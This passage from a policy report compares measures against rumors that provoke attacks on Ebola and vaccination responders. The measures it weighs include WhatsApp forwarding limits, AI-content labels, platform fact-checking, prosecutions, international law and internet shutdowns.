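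The alliance did detect suspicion about the current Ebola epidemic early. The Africa Infodemic Response Alliance's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report 1–15 May 2026* (2026) mentions talk of "Ebola business" when Congo announced the outbreak, about two weeks before crowds burned the first tents. The report gave useful warning of the mood, but a burial team in Mongbwalu could not have learned from it which funeral to avoid. Volunteers who record comments at people's doors are better placed to find that out.

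### Forwarding limits, labels and emergency contacts

WhatsApp cannot read private messages, but it can make them harder to pass on. In 2018, after mobs in India had killed people over rumors about child kidnappers, the company stopped users there from forwarding a message to more than five chats at once. It extended the limit worldwide in 2019. Since April 2020, it has limited messages that have already passed through a long chain of forwards to one chat at a time. WhatsApp said the number of such messages then fell by 70 percent.

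These limits do more against a national rumor than a local one. Someone who forwards a message to five groups of 200 people can still reach 1,000 people, a third of a town of 3,000. The stricter limit applies only after a message has been forwarded several times, and by then most of the town may have seen it. In a 2019 paper, Philipe Melo and colleagues simulated how messages spread through public WhatsApp groups and found that limits delay messages considerably but do not stop highly viral ones. Even a delay of a few hours could help if someone used it to prepare an answer, but the limits also slow true warnings.

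Some AI companies hide a watermark in the pictures and videos their software makes, or attach a signed record of how a file was created and edited. Platforms can use either to label a clip as AI-made. But messaging apps often strip the attached record, and someone who uses a downloaded model can avoid adding any mark. A missing label therefore doesn't show that a clip is real, although viewers may assume it does. Detection software could identify some unlabeled AI-made material, but it makes too many mistakes with compressed files and less common languages.

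An AI label also does nothing about a genuine video with a false caption. Jaidka and colleagues cite data showing that 49 fact-checking organizations handled more visual misinformation of this kind than AI-generated images in 2026. A record of when and where a video was filmed could help. It would have shown that the schoolgirls in Mirpur were filmed more than a year before the HPV campaign began. But it could also identify someone who filmed a mob, so witnesses need to be able to remove it.

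Platforms have also cut back on human checking. Facebook used to pay outside fact-checkers, whose verdicts limited how far a false post could spread. It has wound down programs that helped it detect harmful health claims, according to Reuters. CIIA's *What Meta's new fact checking policy means for the Global South*, a podcast episode from a South African research center, discusses the move by Facebook's owner, Meta, toward notes written by users. Fact-checkers said the change would fuel disinformation. Such notes usually appear only after people who tend to disagree have rated them helpful. That takes time, and there may be few raters who understand Lingala or Pashto.

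Aid agencies can also report posts directly to a platform through special contacts. This is most useful when the platform does not have to decide what is true. In Libya, people called for the GPS coordinates of UNHCR staff addresses, and a moderator could remove a list of addresses without investigating the settlement rumor. But Internews, a nonprofit that supports local media, reported in 2023 that some organizations in Meta's trusted partner program had waited months for a response.

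Agencies could agree in advance with each platform on a contact there who reads the relevant language and answers at night. The platform should also keep a copy of what it removes, because deletions made it impossible to trace the Peshawar videos to their source.

### Prosecuting people who spread rumors

After the killings in Tshopo, a local court sentenced a man to 12 months in prison for accusing someone of spreading the disease, and police arrested about a dozen people, officials told Reuters. Accusing a particular person is a fairly clear offense, because witnesses can say whether the man made the accusation and people in Tshopo knew that the accused could be killed.

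There is no good evidence that the arrests prevented further attacks. The rumor later reached three more provinces, though it might have spread further without the arrests. Courts act too late to stop a crowd that has already gathered. They can deter later crowds only if people expect punishment, and in Congo killers often go free.

Prosecuting people for false claims about Ebola would be riskier because, in places like Ituri, the threat of charges could silence people with genuine complaints. Samson Gerson, the father in Bunia who decided that Ebola was about money, was describing how he thought the hospital treated its patients. During the 2018–20 epidemic, talk of "Ebola business" was partly true, and a broad law against false rumors would have let officials punish people who exposed the kickbacks.

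Officials have used such laws against journalists. In 2023 Congolese police arrested the reporter Stanis Bujakera over an article about the killing of an opposition politician. He spent six months in detention on charges that included spreading false rumors. The case against the radio journalists in Kano raised a similar problem, because their program may have contained an honest report of forced vaccination as well as a false claim about infertility.

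Fear of arrest could also make rumors harder to detect. People told Red Cross volunteers in eastern Congo what they had heard because the volunteers were there to listen. If families think a volunteer's notes could reach the police, they will probably keep quiet.

A narrower law could punish people who call for an attack, publish a health worker's address to expose them to violence, or name someone as a poisoner. Under the Rabat Plan of Action, a set of recommendations that UN-convened experts adopted in 2012, courts should consider the context, the speaker's position and intent, what the speaker said, how many people heard it and how likely it was to cause harm. Courts applying that test would judge a preacher who tells an angry congregation that the nurses are killers very differently from a frightened mother who asks her sister whether it is true.

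### What international law can do

In May 2024 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 2730 on the protection of aid workers, with Russia abstaining. The resolution warns of "the increasing threat of disinformation campaigns and misinformation that undermine trust", according to *Humanitarian Workers Under Threat from Disinformation*, published by IWPR, a nonprofit that supports journalists in conflict zones. It urges states to protect aid workers, including local staff, and to investigate attacks on them. It creates no court or penalty, so it depends on governments that may be unable or unwilling to act.

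The laws of war are more specific, requiring governments and armed groups to respect and protect medical staff. Propaganda and deception are mostly legal in war, but a party to a conflict may not encourage people to break these laws. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had done so by giving Nicaraguan rebels a manual that advised "neutralizing" certain officials. By the same reasoning, an armed group that urged its followers to kill vaccinators would break the law.

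Individuals can also face trial. Someone who persuades fighters to attack a clinic can be guilty of a war crime if the attack takes place or is attempted. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, incitement that nobody acts on is a crime only when it concerns genocide. In 2003, nine years after the broadcasts, a UN tribunal convicted a founder of the Rwandan radio station RTLM of inciting genocide.

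The laws of war cover only armed conflicts and acts connected to them, although the ban on inciting genocide also applies in peacetime. The crowds in Tshopo and the pastors who claimed to cure the illness did not belong to an armed group, so their cases fall under ordinary Congolese law. International law is more useful against groups like M23 than against a panic in a village.

### Switching off the internet

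A government can stop a rumor's online spread within minutes by ordering phone companies to cut internet access. The studies of hate crimes in Germany and India offer some support for shutdowns, because the link between hostile posts and attacks disappeared during internet outages. But they did not cover shutdowns ordered during a panic about responders.

In a 2019 study, Jan Rydzak found that during shutdowns in India, people turned from peaceful protest to violence, which needs less coordination. A shutdown would have little effect on crowds that gather by word of mouth, as in Bafwasende, but it would cut off calls for help from a team under attack and the health ministry's denial.

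Congo's government cut internet access for about three weeks after the election of December 30, 2018, while Ebola was spreading in North Kivu. Residents there were already hearing that the epidemic was a scheme to disrupt the vote, and the shutdown could easily have looked like more proof. Attacks on the response rose in the following months, but there is no evidence that the shutdown contributed.

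### Comparing the measures

Speed here means how soon a measure could affect a rumor that has just begun.

| Measure | Evidence on belief | Evidence on attacks | Speed | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks by WhatsApp | Better knowledge in Zimbabwe; small gains in South Africa | None | Hours, once someone knows the facts | Misses people who distrust the sender |
| Warnings in advance | Some protection against the claim described | None | Weeks to prepare, then already in place | May introduce the rumor to new people |
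| Corrective chatbots | About 7 points out of 100 soon after an event; lasting effects vary | None; no change in support for violence in one US experiment | Minutes per person, if people use them | Errors, and poor access in many languages |
| Monitoring and health lines | Not tested | None | Same day for a call; days or weeks for a report | Salaries and subscriptions |
| Forwarding limits | Not tested; they slow the spread | None | Immediate | Slows true warnings too |
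| AI labels and provenance records | Not tested on rumors about responders | None | Immediate, if the mark survives | False confidence in unlabeled clips |
| Emergency contacts at platforms | Not tested | None | Hours at best, months at worst | Staff who know the language; lost evidence |
| Prosecutions | Not tested | None | Weeks or months | Silences critics and honest reports |
| International law | Not tested | None | Years | Weak enforcement |
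| Internet shutdowns | Not tested | Mixed, and none on responders | Minutes | Cuts off denials and calls for help |
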